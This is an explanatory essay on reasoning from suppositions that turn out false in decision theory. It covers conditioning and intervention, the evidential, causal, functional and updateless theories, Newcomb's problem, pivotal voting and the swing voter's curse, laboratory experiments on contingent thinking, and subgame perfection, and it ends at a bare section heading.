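# Reasoning in decision theory about situations that turn out not to hold

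## Why a decision needs suppositions that may turn out false

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among options, given what she believes and what she wants. Most of the philosophers, economists, statisticians and computer scientists who work on it start from the same idea. The agent should work out what each option might lead to, weigh the results by how likely and how good they are, and take the option with the highest total. Because she takes only one option, most of the results she considers never happen. She may also have to plan a reply to a move that nobody makes, or a response to an observation she never gets. Decision theorists disagree about how to reason from such situations, and in some problems the method an agent uses can change her payoff by a million dollars.

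Anyone who chooses by comparing options has to put a value on the option she rejects, and to do that she reasons from a supposition that turns out false. *The Predictive Role of Counterfactuals*, by the economists Di Tillio, Gilboa and Samuelson (2011), gives the example of a pedestrian at the kerb with a car coming. She thinks that she will get hit if she crosses in front of the car and will be safe if she waits until it has passed, so she waits. The paper points out that once she has decided, all but one of her "if" thoughts concern things that did not happen. Yet the thought about getting hit was her reason for waiting. If she had refused to consider crossing because she was not going to cross, she would have had no reason to wait.

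### What a decision problem fixes

A decision problem consists of an agent, the acts open to her, their possible outcomes, her probabilities, and her utilities, which are numbers for how much she wants each outcome. An act is something she can do at the moment of choice. An observation is something she learns before that moment. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make. For example, a pedestrian's policy might be to wait if a car is coming and otherwise cross. If she sees a car, she waits, and the rule for crossing goes unused. The supposed situation is the circumstance an agent reasons from, whether or not it holds.

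Most of the problems in this literature exist only as a paragraph of text, so the wording matters a great deal. A problem statement consists of the sentences that define the problem and specify what the agent may take for granted. Each of these sentences is a stipulation. A stipulation may hold in every alternative the agent considers, or only in the one that comes about. For a pedestrian deciding whether to cross a road, "The road is dry" holds whether she crosses or waits. "The pedestrian gets home unhurt" may also be true, but it is true because she waited, so she should not assume it when she considers crossing.

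### Two ways of supposing

English has two forms for supposing something, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates with a well-known pair of sentences: "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" and "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." The first, an indicative, is true because somebody killed Kennedy. The second, a counterfactual, is false as far as anyone knows, because Oswald acted alone. To judge the indicative, we keep everything we know, including the assassination, and ask who else could have done it. To judge the counterfactual, we go back to just before the shots, remove Oswald and let events run on, so Kennedy might not be killed.

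The word "counterfactual" is a little misleading, since the supposition need not be false. A doctor might say, "If Jones had taken arsenic, he would have just the symptoms he has now," to argue that Jones did take arsenic. Similarly, while the pedestrian is deliberating, she does not yet know which of her two suppositions is false.

The hard part of supposing is deciding which facts to keep. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the problem in 1947 with a match that nobody strikes. If someone had struck it, it would have lit, but only if there was oxygen and the match was dry. One has to keep those facts and drop the fact that the match stayed unlit, even though that fact is also logically compatible with striking it. A rule to keep whatever would still be true if someone struck the match does not help, because it relies on another counterfactual. Context settles some cases. Quine gave the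 example of Caesar in command during the Korean War. If the conversation is about Caesar's brutality, he would use the atom bomb, and if it is about his weapons, he would use catapults. In a decision problem, the problem statement has to supply that context, and many statements supply only part of it.

Conditioning is the formal counterpart of the indicative. To suppose A, the agent restricts her probabilities to the cases where A holds:

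P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

When P(A) = 0 the formula has no value, because there are no cases left to restrict to.

Intervention is the usual formal counterpart of the counterfactual. It needs a causal model, which is a graph with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly influences, together with a probability for each variable given its parents (the variables whose arrows point at it). The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised an operation, written do(A = a), that sets A to the value a, ignores whatever normally causes A, and leaves every other dependence in the model alone. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give the rule for a full assignment of values that agrees with A = a:

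P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(A = a)) = the product of P(vᵢ | parents of Vᵢ) over every variable except A

Any assignment that disagrees with A = a gets probability zero.

*Decision theory*, a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which the season influences whether last Wednesday was sunny, and the sun and the day of the week influence how many people went to the beach. Suppose summer and winter are equally likely, and the sun shines on 80% of summer days and 20% of winter days. Conditioning on a sunny Wednesday and intervening to make Wednesday sunny both raise the expected number of people at the beach. But conditioning also raises the probability of summer from 50% to 80%, while intervening leaves it at 50%, because sunshine does not cause summer.

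The difference between conditioning on an action and supposing it by intervention can matter a great deal for a choice. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) imagine an agent who can take either a $1 note or a $100 note, but not both. Someone who conditions on her taking the $1 note will guess that she had a reason, such as a stranger nearby who pays $1,000 for every $1 note. But if we suppose by intervention that she takes the $1 note, we leave the rest of the scene unchanged, and she ends up $99 worse off than if she had taken the $100 note.

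### Four decision theories

Yudkowsky and Soares, drawing on earlier work by Gibbard and Harper, write expected utility in a form that the rival theories can share:

EU(a) = the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o, supposing a) × U(o)

Here a is an act and U(o) is the utility of outcome o. Nearly all of the disagreement is about the words "supposing a".

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on choosing it. "Supposing a" means conditioning on the act a and on whatever the agent has observed. She picks the act she would be happiest to learn she was going to perform. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* credits the theory with avoiding the notion of causation, which Bertrand Russell and others thought too muddled to be useful. The theory's weakness is that conditioning on an act of probability zero means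 dividing by zero. In the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the agent ignores any such act, so an agent who starts out certain that she will do something does it, whatever else she knows. They credit this observation to Wolfgang Spohn. Game theorists have ways to fix the same problem for moves that no player makes.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. For CDT, "supposing a" means do(a) in Pearl's notation. The notation came later than the theory. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, notes that the earliest formulations used counterfactuals and hardly mentioned causation. Hedden (2023), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, holds that judging an act by what would likely happen if one performed it is a separate and better theory, since an act can cause a good outcome that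 would have come about anyway. Gallow takes the two to be the same theory. Their disagreement doesn't affect the problems with predictors below, at least on the usual reading of "would", which holds the past fixed.

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent chooses the output of her decision procedure that would be best if every process computing that procedure gave the same output. They compare the agent and an accurate model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither influences the other. An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) intervenes on her own bodily act, but an FDT agent intervenes on the output of the procedure, and everything that depends on that output changes along with it. However, a procedure that returns "cooperate" on a given input does so of logical necessity,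 so imagining it returning "defect" means imagining a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this, and they call it the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, an agent chooses the policy that is best by the probabilities she held before any observation, and then follows it. A UDT agent who sees a car still considers the cases in which she would have seen an empty road. The distinction between UDT and FDT is not sharp. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent ranks policies. MacDermott and colleagues class FDT as updateless for that sort of reason, but warn that the two theories are hard to compare while neither has a full formal definition.

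### Newcomb's problem

In 1960 the physicist William Newcomb thought up the problem that separates these theories, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right about such choices 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box. She has since gone away.

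| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent conditions on each act in turn. If she one-boxes, box B is full with probability 0.99, and if she two-boxes, with probability 0.01. Counting utility in dollars, she gets:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

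She takes one box, and she would do so even with a much worse predictor, because taking one box has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

A CDT agent reasons that the box is already full or already empty and that nothing she does now will change that. Let p be her probability that it is full. Under do(one-box) she expects $1,000,000 × p, and under do(two-box) she expects $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so she takes both boxes. The predictor could foresee this choice, so she typically leaves with $1,000.

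An FDT agent calculates the same values as the EDT agent, $990,000 and $11,000, because the predictor's model of her also changes when she supposes a different output. A UDT agent one-boxes too. She has nothing to observe beforehand, so her policies are just the two acts, and she ranks them by how the predictor would have responded to each. *Decision theory* traces the difference to which variable the agent sets when she imagines choosing differently. If she sets her action, she two-boxes. If she sets the circuitry in her head that the predictor examined, she one-boxes, even though every arrow in the graph is then an ordinary physical cause. She also one-boxes if she sets the output of the computation that her head carries out.

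Philosophers have disagreed about the right answer for more than fifty years. One-boxers argue that almost everyone who took one box left with a million. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents an argument for two-boxing in which an imaginary friend has looked inside box B and will signal which choice would be better for the agent. The friend will signal "both" whatever she saw. The agent therefore knows the advice without the signal, and it is hard to see why the agent should ignore it. Two-boxers add that people in business class are richer than people in economy, but buying a more expensive ticket does not make anyone rich. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to the act she foresees, not to the reasoning behind it, so anyone who predictably takes one box gets the money.

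A medical case counts against conditioning. Suppose that smoking is harmless but that one gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. The textbook sets the value of smoking at 1 and of cancer at −10, and the probability of cancer at 0.8 if one smokes and 0.2 if one does not. Conditioning gives smoking a value of −7 and abstaining a value of −2, so a straightforward EDT agent abstains, although smoking leaves her better off by 1 whether or not she has the gene. CDT and FDT agents both smoke. The FDT agent treats this case differently from Newcomb's problem because a gene, unlike a predictor, contains no model of her reasoning. Some evidentialists avoid the EDT result by giving the agent more precise knowledge of her own inclinations, but that agent then two-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

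Much of the disagreement between EDT and CDT is about whether the predictor's stipulated 99% accuracy also holds in the situations an agent supposes. An EDT agent applies it both when she supposes that she takes one box and when she supposes that she takes two. A CDT agent who is sure that she will two-box thinks box B is 99% likely to be empty, and she keeps this probability when she supposes, by intervention, that she takes one box. In that supposed situation, the predictor has almost certainly made a mistake. She treats the accuracy as a fact about what actually happens, which need not hold in an alternative she is going to reject, and the wording of the problem allows this reading.

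### How a supposed situation can fail to hold

Sometimes the supposed situation was possible but did not happen. For example, a coin could have landed tails but landed heads. Tails had a positive probability before the toss, so conditioning on it causes no problem.

The agent's own choice can also prevent the situation. The pedestrian decides to wait, so she is never in front of the car. The probability that she steps out depends on her deliberation. If she becomes certain that she will wait, that probability falls to zero, and an evidential reasoner cannot condition on stepping out. Intervention still gives an answer, because the causal model covers what would follow from stepping out even if she never does.

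In other problems, an observation rules out the situation before the agent chooses. For example, she has seen that a coin landed heads. EDT and CDT agents both condition on what they have seen, so they ignore what would have happened after tails. A UDT agent still gives tails the probability of one-half it had before she looked, and this leads to her strangest choices.

A situation can also be logically impossible. If a deterministic decision procedure returns "one-box" on some input, then the statement that it returns "two-box" on that input is a contradiction, just like the statement that 6288 + 1048 is 7337. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a logically or mathematically false statement were true. Someone who has worked out the sum cannot evaluate such a claim by conditioning on the false answer, because that answer has probability zero. An ordinary causal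 graph does not help either, because it has no variable for the result of a sum. Yudkowsky and Soares use a graph of logical dependence, but someone has to supply it, and they concede that it is not yet clear how to construct one.

These descriptions can all fit a single event. The pedestrian could have stepped out in front of the car but didn't, her own choice prevented it, and afterwards she can see that she is still on the kerb. If her brain is a deterministic procedure, it is also contradictory to suppose that this same procedure, facing this same car, sends her into the road. Whether a supposition is merely false or also contradictory therefore depends partly on how one describes the agent.

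### What a false supposition is good for

The pedestrian must consider what would happen if she crossed, because the expected value of crossing is an average over the possible outcomes. It is less obvious why anyone should keep thinking about a rejected option afterwards, or how evidence can support one claim about something that never happened better than another. Di Tillio and colleagues compare the questions of what would have happened if a person had put her hand in the fire, what would have happened if the US government had rescued Lehman Brothers in September 2008, and what would happen if there were no gravity. Everybody can answer the first, people can offer arguments about the second, and nobody can answer the third.

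Their model explains the difference. A hypothesis is a set of possible histories of the world, and each hypothesis has a weight. The reasoner discards hypotheses that events refute. To judge what would have happened on another course of events, she takes the surviving hypotheses that also fit the supposed history on its own, and adds up their weights for each outcome. Almost every surviving hypothesis about fire leads to a burnt hand, while surviving hypotheses about bail-outs lead to conflicting outcomes. No observation has tested hypotheses about a world without gravity. New evidence can also improve beliefs about what did not happen. If John studies for an exam instead of going to a party, and fails, his failure is good evidence that he would also have failed if he had gone to the party.

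A strict Bayesian, who assigns all her probability to complete individual histories, cannot reason like this, because no single history contains both what happened and what did not. She needs more than those probabilities to answer the question about the fire.

The main result of Di Tillio and colleagues limits what a logically omniscient reasoner, meaning one who has considered every hypothesis and drawn every consequence, can learn from imagining an alternative history. If she is certain how that history would have turned out, adding the outcome to her data as if she had observed it changes none of her predictions about the actual world. The imagined observation could only refute hypotheses to which she already gave no weight, since otherwise she would not have been certain of it. The proof also covers cases where she is certain only of a range of outcomes, and the economists expect a similar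 result for probabilistic suppositions under reasonable assumptions.

Di Tillio and colleagues suggest that some counterfactual beliefs are left over from earlier decisions and might as well fade. Other counterfactual beliefs bring in assumptions from outside the reasoner's model, as when statisticians fill in missing data. This can improve a forecast when data are scarce, but people tend to imagine the alternative history that suits their politics. The strongest explanation for why people ask what would have happened is that they are not omniscient, and the question can help them notice a regularity they had overlooked or expose a hypothesis they trusted too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments by the psychologist Ruth Byrne that are consistent with this. People who thought about how an event might have gone differently, and made plans based on it, did better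 in similar situations later, while people who dwelt on how it could have been worse did not improve.

The result concerns using a supposition as evidence after events have shown it to be false. Di Tillio and colleagues insist that a person must still work out each branch before deciding. Their model is also about one person and her own forecasts, whereas in Newcomb's problem somebody else is forecasting too. Similarly, a driver slows down because a child at the kerb looks as if she would run out after her ball, even though the child then stays where she is.

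## Voting as if your vote decides

A vote is pivotal if it changes the result, given how the others vote. Hardly any vote in a large election is pivotal. The standard view in economics is that even a voter who knows this should decide how to vote by considering only the case in which her vote is pivotal, because her choice makes no difference in any other case.

*Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (Esponda and Vespa, 2012) illustrates this with a voting problem. A jar holds seven red balls and three blue ones, and one ball is drawn at random. The voter does not see it, but two computers do. If the ball is red, both computers vote red. If it is blue, each computer votes blue with probability 1/2, independently of the other. The voter knows these rules but not how the computers voted. She casts the third vote and wins $2 if the majority picks the ball's colour.

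Red looks like the obvious choice, since the ball is red with probability 0.7. The four possible cases point the other way.

| Ball | Computers' votes | Probability | If she votes red | If she votes blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Both red | 0.7 | Wins | Wins |
| Blue | Both red | 0.075 | Loses | Loses |
| Blue | One red, one blue | 0.15 | Loses | Wins |
| Blue | Both blue | 0.075 | Wins | Wins |

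Voting blue wins with probability 0.7 + 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.925, and voting red wins with probability 0.7 + 0.075 = 0.775. The difference is 0.15, which is the probability that the computers disagree and her vote is pivotal. In the other three cases she gets the same result however she votes, so they cancel out when she compares her options:

EU(blue) − EU(red) = P(pivotal) × [EU(blue | pivotal) − EU(red | pivotal)]

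Here the difference is 0.15 × ($2 − $0), or 30 cents. The probability of being pivotal affects the size of the difference but not its sign. If that probability were one in a million, blue would still be the better vote, though by very little. But such a small probability would matter to someone deciding whether voting is worth a trip to the polls.

The voter supposes that she is pivotal by conditioning on it, which is possible because P(pivotal) is above zero. The computers disagree only when the ball is blue, so supposing that they disagree, which doesn't require believing it, raises the probability of blue from 0.3 to 1. If she is offered a separate bet on the ball's colour at even odds, she should bet on red, and she can do so consistently while voting blue. Her choice of colour in the bet matters in every row of the table, not just the third, and red is more likely overall.

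She could also reach the answer without the word "pivotal". If the ball is red, the computers have already settled the outcome, so her vote can matter only if the ball is blue, and then only a blue vote can help. Esponda and Vespa treat the two arguments as equivalent. EDT, CDT, FDT and UDT also recommend voting blue, because the computers neither predict the voter nor run her decision procedure, and her vote is no evidence about theirs.

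Some of the stipulations are essential, though. If the computers voted by tossing coins, she would learn nothing about the ball from a disagreement between them, and she should vote red. The argument also assumes that only the winning colour matters. The paper *Voting as Communicating* considers elections with several candidates in which each vote also slightly shifts the winner's policy. A vote for an extreme party can then have an effect even if the party loses, so the usual pivotal reasoning no longer applies.

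### The swing voter's curse

In 1994 Illinois had 6,119,001 registered voters. About 3.1 million of them voted for governor, but only about 2.1 million voted on a proposed amendment to the state constitution. Many people therefore went to the polls but left the amendment question blank. The amendment comes first on the Illinois ballot, so they didn't skip it because they were tired from answering earlier questions.

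Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, offer an explanation that does not depend on the cost of voting. In their example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative that might be expensive. Everybody would rather switch if the alternative is cheap and keep the status quo if it is expensive. At least one voter knows the cost, but nobody knows how many do. The rest think the cost is high with probability 0.9.

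Suppose all the uninformed voters follow their opinion and vote for the status quo. One of them can be pivotal only if somebody has voted for the alternative. Only informed voters would do that, and only if the cost is low. So whenever her vote matters, the alternative is the better choice, and she should vote for it even though she is 90% confident in the status quo. But if all the uninformed voters reasoned this way and switched, each of them would have a reason to switch back.

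If the other uninformed voters abstain, one more uninformed vote can matter only when there is exactly one informed voter. Voting the same way as the informed voter changes nothing, and voting the other way creates a tie, which a coin toss settles. By voting, the uninformed voter can therefore do harm but no good. The swing voter's curse is that a less informed voter can be strictly better off abstaining than voting for either candidate, even when voting is no burden to her.

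An FDT agent would reach the same answer by different reasoning. If she thinks the uninformed voters all share her decision procedure, she supposes they all do what she does. If they all abstain, the informed voters decide and the better option is certain to win.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove a more general result for elections that also include partisans, who back one candidate whatever the facts. The number of voters is uncertain, and each voter has some chance of knowing which candidate is better. They show that an uninformed independent who is indifferent between voting for the two candidates strictly prefers to abstain. A vote can save a candidate who is one vote behind from losing, but that candidate is more likely to be the worse one, since all the informed independents vote for the better one. Fey and Kim (2000) address an error in the paper but still credit it with this result.

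In the model of *Aggregating Information by Voting*, many citizens can abstain even when every citizen has some evidence and leans towards one of the policies. They ignore their own evidence because other people are more likely to vote for the better policy than for the worse one.

### The bidder who supposes that she wins

Feddersen and Pesendorfer took their idea from auction theory. Several companies bid for an oil lease, and each has a private estimate of what the lease is worth. If every company bids its estimate, the one with the highest estimate wins. That company has probably paid too much, since all the others had evidence that the lease was worth less. Economists call this the winner's curse.

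To avoid the winner's curse, a bidder should ask what the lease would be worth if her bid were the highest, and bid less than she would if she were the only bidder. Suppose she knows that her rivals bid more when their estimates are higher. If she wins with a bid of b, every rival's estimate must be below the level at which that rival would have bid b. She should take this into account before she bids, even though she will probably lose. If she loses, she gets nothing and pays nothing, so the accuracy of her estimate doesn't matter to her.

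The bidder's supposition is a little more complicated than the voter's. In the ball problem, whether the voter is pivotal depends entirely on the computers, but a bidder's own offer helps determine whether she wins. A higher offer wins against more optimistic rivals, so she has to work out what she could infer from winning separately for each bid she considers.

### Voting against computers in the laboratory

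People often bid too much in auction experiments, but voting experiments looked more encouraging at first. In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009), Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey found that voters acted as if they knew about the curse, and that turnout and winning margins were close to the theory's predictions. However, voters did not adjust fully, and their behavior varied between individuals.

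However, an uninformed person might abstain without thinking about being pivotal, just because she believes that people who don't know should leave the decision to people who do. Esponda and Vespa also point out that experimenters cannot tell whether a vote is a mistake unless they know what the voter expected the others to do. In their own experiment, they replaced the other voters with computers and told participants the rules the computers followed, to remove this uncertainty.

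They ran their experiments at New York University with 237 people, each of whom took part in only one version. In the basic version, participants played 45 rounds of the ball problem with different mixtures of balls and different probabilities that a computer would vote blue on a blue ball. In some rounds the colours switched roles, so nobody could succeed by always voting blue.

By round 40, only 19% of the 60 people who got no feedback between rounds had settled on the right vote, compared with 47% of the 58 who learned the result after each round. Most of the others tended to vote for the more common colour in the jar, or for the colour that the computers were more likely to choose, rather than at random.

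Hints did very little. Esponda and Vespa asked participants how likely the ball was to be blue if one computer voted red and the other blue. Of the 76 people still voting wrongly, 38 gave the right answer, but only one of them voted correctly in all of the next four rounds. A written explanation of the best vote worked better, raising the share of correct voters from 28% to 57% among people without feedback and from 52% to 62% among people with it. Some of this improvement was imitation. The first round after the explanation exactly matched the example in the text, and 75% voted correctly, but many of them went wrong when the colours switched.

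In a sequential version, another 58 people saw the computers' votes before casting their own. After 45 rounds, they advised a future participant on how to vote, including in cases where the computers had disagreed. 78% chose correctly, so most of them could evidently work out what a disagreement meant when they saw one. After 93 rounds, the same people gave advice for a vote in which the computers' choices would be hidden. Only 21% got it right, about the same share as among people who had never played the sequential version.

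The comparison counts against two other explanations. Most participants drew conclusions from other votes well in the sequential version, which suggests that the mistakes didn't come from a general inability to do so. Most also learned what to do when their vote was pivotal, even though this happened to a typical participant only about seven times in the first 45 sequential rounds. This makes it unlikely that they ignored the problem because their votes rarely mattered. In the published version, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (2014), Esponda and Vespa attribute the mistakes to the difficulty of learning from hypothetical events.

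Participants had the same difficulty when the computers knew nothing about the ball. In this version, each of the 61 participants won if at least one of the three votes matched the ball's colour. One computer voted at random, and the second always voted red if the first had voted blue. At least one computer always voted red, so the participant's vote could help only if it was blue. About 64% of participants had still not settled on blue by round 40.

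Many people choose better when the problem is described differently, even if they learn nothing new about the computers' votes. Niederle and Vespa's survey of this research, *Cognitive Limitations* (2023), describes an experiment with the same jar of seven red and three blue balls. One computer always votes red, and the other votes for the ball's true colour. Voting blue wins for certain, while voting red wins 70% of the time. Only about 15% of people voted blue. When the experimenters explained that a participant's vote would count only if the computers disagreed, 54% voted blue. This was also true in the original problem, but participants had to work it out themselves. Niederle and Vespa call this a failure of contingent thinking, in which a person chooses well only when the description directs her to the cases that matter. The 46% who still voted red must have had some other difficulty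 as well.

How well people reason from the assumption that their vote is decisive can depend on the game. In *Essays in Experimental Economics*, Ward found that many participants voted as this reasoning recommends in several variations on a jury game, but largely failed to do so in another. He suggests that the other voters' strategies in that game were counterintuitive, which may have made it hard to draw conclusions from their votes.

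A ballot can also make the better choice easier. In *The Case for Nil Votes*, Ambrus, Greiner and Sastro gave voters an explicit option to vote for nobody. As they had predicted, this reduced the number of uninformed votes, whether voting was compulsory or voluntary.

### Is the uncertainty itself the problem?

In the ball problem, a voter has to pick out the one case that matters, whereas in other problems she has to keep every case in mind because they all matter. *Failures in Contingent Reasoning* (Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa, 2019) examines whether people find this hard because there are several cases or because they do not know which one is real.

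Researchers have used a problem about buying a company. The company is worth either 20 or 120 to its current owner, with equal probability, and 1.5 times as much to the buyer. She names a price without knowing the value, and the sale goes through if her price is at least the owner's value. If she offers 120, she always buys the company, but she loses 90 if it is worth 20 to the owner and gains 60 if it is worth 120, for an average loss of 15. If she offers 20, she buys the company only when it is worth 20 to the owner, and she then gains 10, for an average gain of 5. As in an auction, she has to consider what she would be getting if her offer succeeded.

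In the comparison version, both companies exist, and the buyer names one price that applies to each. A price of 20 is sure to gain her 10. A price of 120 loses her 90 on one company and gains her 60 on the other, so she is sure to lose 30 overall. She still has to work out the same four results, but without uncertainty. The experimenters doubled the payoffs in the one-company version so that the average payoffs would match.

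The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 188 did the uncertain version while 183 did the certain one. Nobody got feedback. The first 20 rounds favoured the low price, and the next five used values closer together, such as 48 and 54, which favoured the high price. To count as maximizing, a participant had to offer exactly the low value in rounds 16 to 20 and exactly the high value in rounds 21 to 25.

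In the uncertain version, 19.7% of people consistently offered the right price, compared with 41.5% in the certain version. Having to think about two values also made the task harder. When a further 428 people could buy a single company whose value they knew, 62.6% consistently offered the right price. About half of the 43-percentage-point gap between this group and the people who faced uncertainty came from the uncertainty, and about half came from having to consider two companies.

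A taste for gambling might explain some of the high offers in the first part, but it cannot explain the results of the second, where the high price was better for anybody who prefers more money to less. With values of 48 and 54, for example, a buyer who offers 54 gains either 18 or 27, while a buyer who offers 48 gains either 24 or nothing. There, 47.9% of people in the uncertain version always offered the high price, compared with 65% in the certain version.

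The experimenters also repeated the comparison with the 428 people who had practised on single companies. The practice helped, but still fewer of them maximized under uncertainty (27.8%) than without it (47.2%).

The advice that participants wrote for others suggests that people in the uncertain version went wrong by overlooking some of the possible cases. Only 26.6% of them mentioned all four combinations of price and value, compared with 52.5% in the certain version. According to Niederle and Vespa, people who offered the high price tended to write about the possible gain of 60 and leave out the possible loss of 90. A buyer has to look at both companies to calculate her profit when both exist, but when there is only one, she can imagine that it is the valuable one and stop there. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues stress that the two versions are different problems, so this is a stronger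 change than the rewording in the voting experiment.

### Choosing in advance

Economists often collect data by asking participants to reason about contingencies. In the strategy method, a participant says what she would do in each situation that might arise, before she knows which one will. This gives experimenters an answer for every situation, including replies to moves that nobody makes. Experimenters who use the method assume that people choose in advance as they would on the spot, but the voting results give some reason to doubt this. Esponda and Vespa avoided the strategy method in their sequential experiment because they feared that going through every scenario would teach people to think hypothetically.

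Beliefs can also depend on when people form them. By the usual Bayesian standard, the belief a person says she would hold if she saw some evidence should match the belief she holds after seeing it. *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2023) found that the two differ. It separates two possible reasons for the difference, which are that the person is reasoning about evidence she has not yet seen and that she is comparing several possible pieces of evidence at once.

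Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through Uncertainty*, report a similar gap in people's choices. They used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or compete. A player does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both compete. Many participants competed when they knew the other player had competed, and also when they knew the other had cooperated, but cooperated when they did not know.

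This violates what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. If a person prefers x to y when she knows that an event has happened, and also when she knows that it hasn't, she should prefer x when she doesn't know. The cancellation in the voting example relies on a closely related idea, that cases where the choice makes no difference should not affect the choice. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992), Tversky and Shafir suggest that a person may have one reason for choosing x if the event happens and a different reason if it doesn't. Until she knows whether it has happened, she has no clear reason for x and may choose something else. They found that people follow the principle once they know what they would prefer in each case, much as voters do better when someone points out the case that matters.

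### What counts as a mistake

These experiments show that many people are bad at reasoning from situations they have to imagine, even when they can handle the same situations once they see them. The experiments don't settle whether people should reason from imagined situations. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky distinguish how people make decisions from how rational people should make them. In the ball problem, the table shows how a rational person should vote. Anyone who would rather have a 92.5% chance of $2 than a 77.5% chance should vote blue, even if everyone else in the laboratory votes red.

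Other cases are less clear, because people may disagree with the rule. Esponda and Vespa (2023), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, tested a problem due to Daniel Ellsberg. A jar holds 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or blue in unknown proportions. One option pays $10 if the ball is yellow or blue, the other if it is red or blue. Blue pays $10 either way, so by the sure-thing principle only red and yellow should affect the choice. Niederle and Vespa report that 42% of people failed the test, which compared this description with one that set the blue balls aside. They add that nobody has directly tested whether such people want to follow the principle. Someone who rejects it on reflection is not making the same kind of mistake as someone who accepts it but loses track of the blue balls.

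The prisoner's dilemma raises a further difficulty, because an EDT agent could make exactly the choices that Shafir and Tversky observed even if she had thought everything through. Suppose she thinks that the other player reasons much as she does. Before she learns his move, her own cooperation is evidence that he will cooperate too, so she may cooperate. Once she knows his move, her choice is no longer evidence about it, so she competes.

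Shafir and Tversky see Newcomb's problem as another case where people fail to think through each possibility. An EDT agent would take both boxes if she knew that box B was full, and also if she knew it was empty. When she does not know, she takes only box B. A two-boxer would agree that this is an error. A one-boxer would reply that the sure-thing principle does not apply when the agent's choice is evidence about what is in the box. No experiment on how people choose can settle this dispute. The voter in the ball problem can ignore the dispute, because the computers would have cast the same votes whichever colour she chose.

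## Moves in a game that are never reached

The voter in the ball problem supposes that she is pivotal, which happens with probability 0.15. When players move in turn, an equally important situation can have probability zero because the players' own choices rule it out. Game theorists call a point in a game off-path if play does not reach it when all players follow their strategies. A strategy is a policy for the whole game, so it assigns a move even to points the player never expects to reach.

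In a standard example, one firm (the entrant) decides whether to enter a market that another firm (the incumbent) has to itself. If the entrant comes in, the incumbent can fight a price war or accommodate the entrant. The table gives the entrant's payoff first.

| | Incumbent would fight | Incumbent would accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Enter | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only her own strategy. This game has two Nash equilibria in which neither player randomizes. In one, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates. The entrant would get 0 instead of 1 by staying out, and the incumbent would get −1 instead of 1 by fighting. In the other, the entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight. The entrant would get −1 instead of 0 by entering, and the incumbent already gets 2, the most it can get. Planning to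 fight doesn't reduce the incumbent's payoff, because the entrant stays out.

In the second equilibrium, the firm stays out of the market because it expects a price war if it enters, so the price war never happens. Somebody who recorded only the actual moves would see the firm pass up a market where it could earn 1, and would not know why.

In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a test that rejects this equilibrium. A subgame is the rest of a game from a point where the player to move knows everything that has happened so far. Strategies are subgame perfect if they form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including the off-path ones. After entry, the incumbent chooses between fighting, which gives it −1, and accommodating, which gives it 1. The threat to fight therefore fails the test, and the only subgame perfect outcome is entry and accommodation. Balkenborg and Winter note in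 *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction* that subgame perfection coincides with backward induction in games of perfect information, where players see every earlier move. Backward induction solves the last decisions first and works back to the start.

The incumbent would do better if it could sign a contract beforehand that forced it to fight, because the entrant would then stay out. But signing is an extra move that the problem statement does not include. Threatening someone who can predict the response is also a different problem.

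The voter's formula shows why the incumbent's plan needs a separate test. Let q be the probability of entry. At the start of the game, a plan to fight is worth 2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q to the incumbent, and a plan to accommodate is worth 2(1 − q) + q = 2 − q. Accommodating is better by 2q, so even a tiny probability of entry settles the choice, as in the ball problem. At q = 0, however, the two plans tie. Subgame perfection breaks the tie by supposing that entry has happened and comparing the payoffs from there.

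### Beliefs after an event of probability zero

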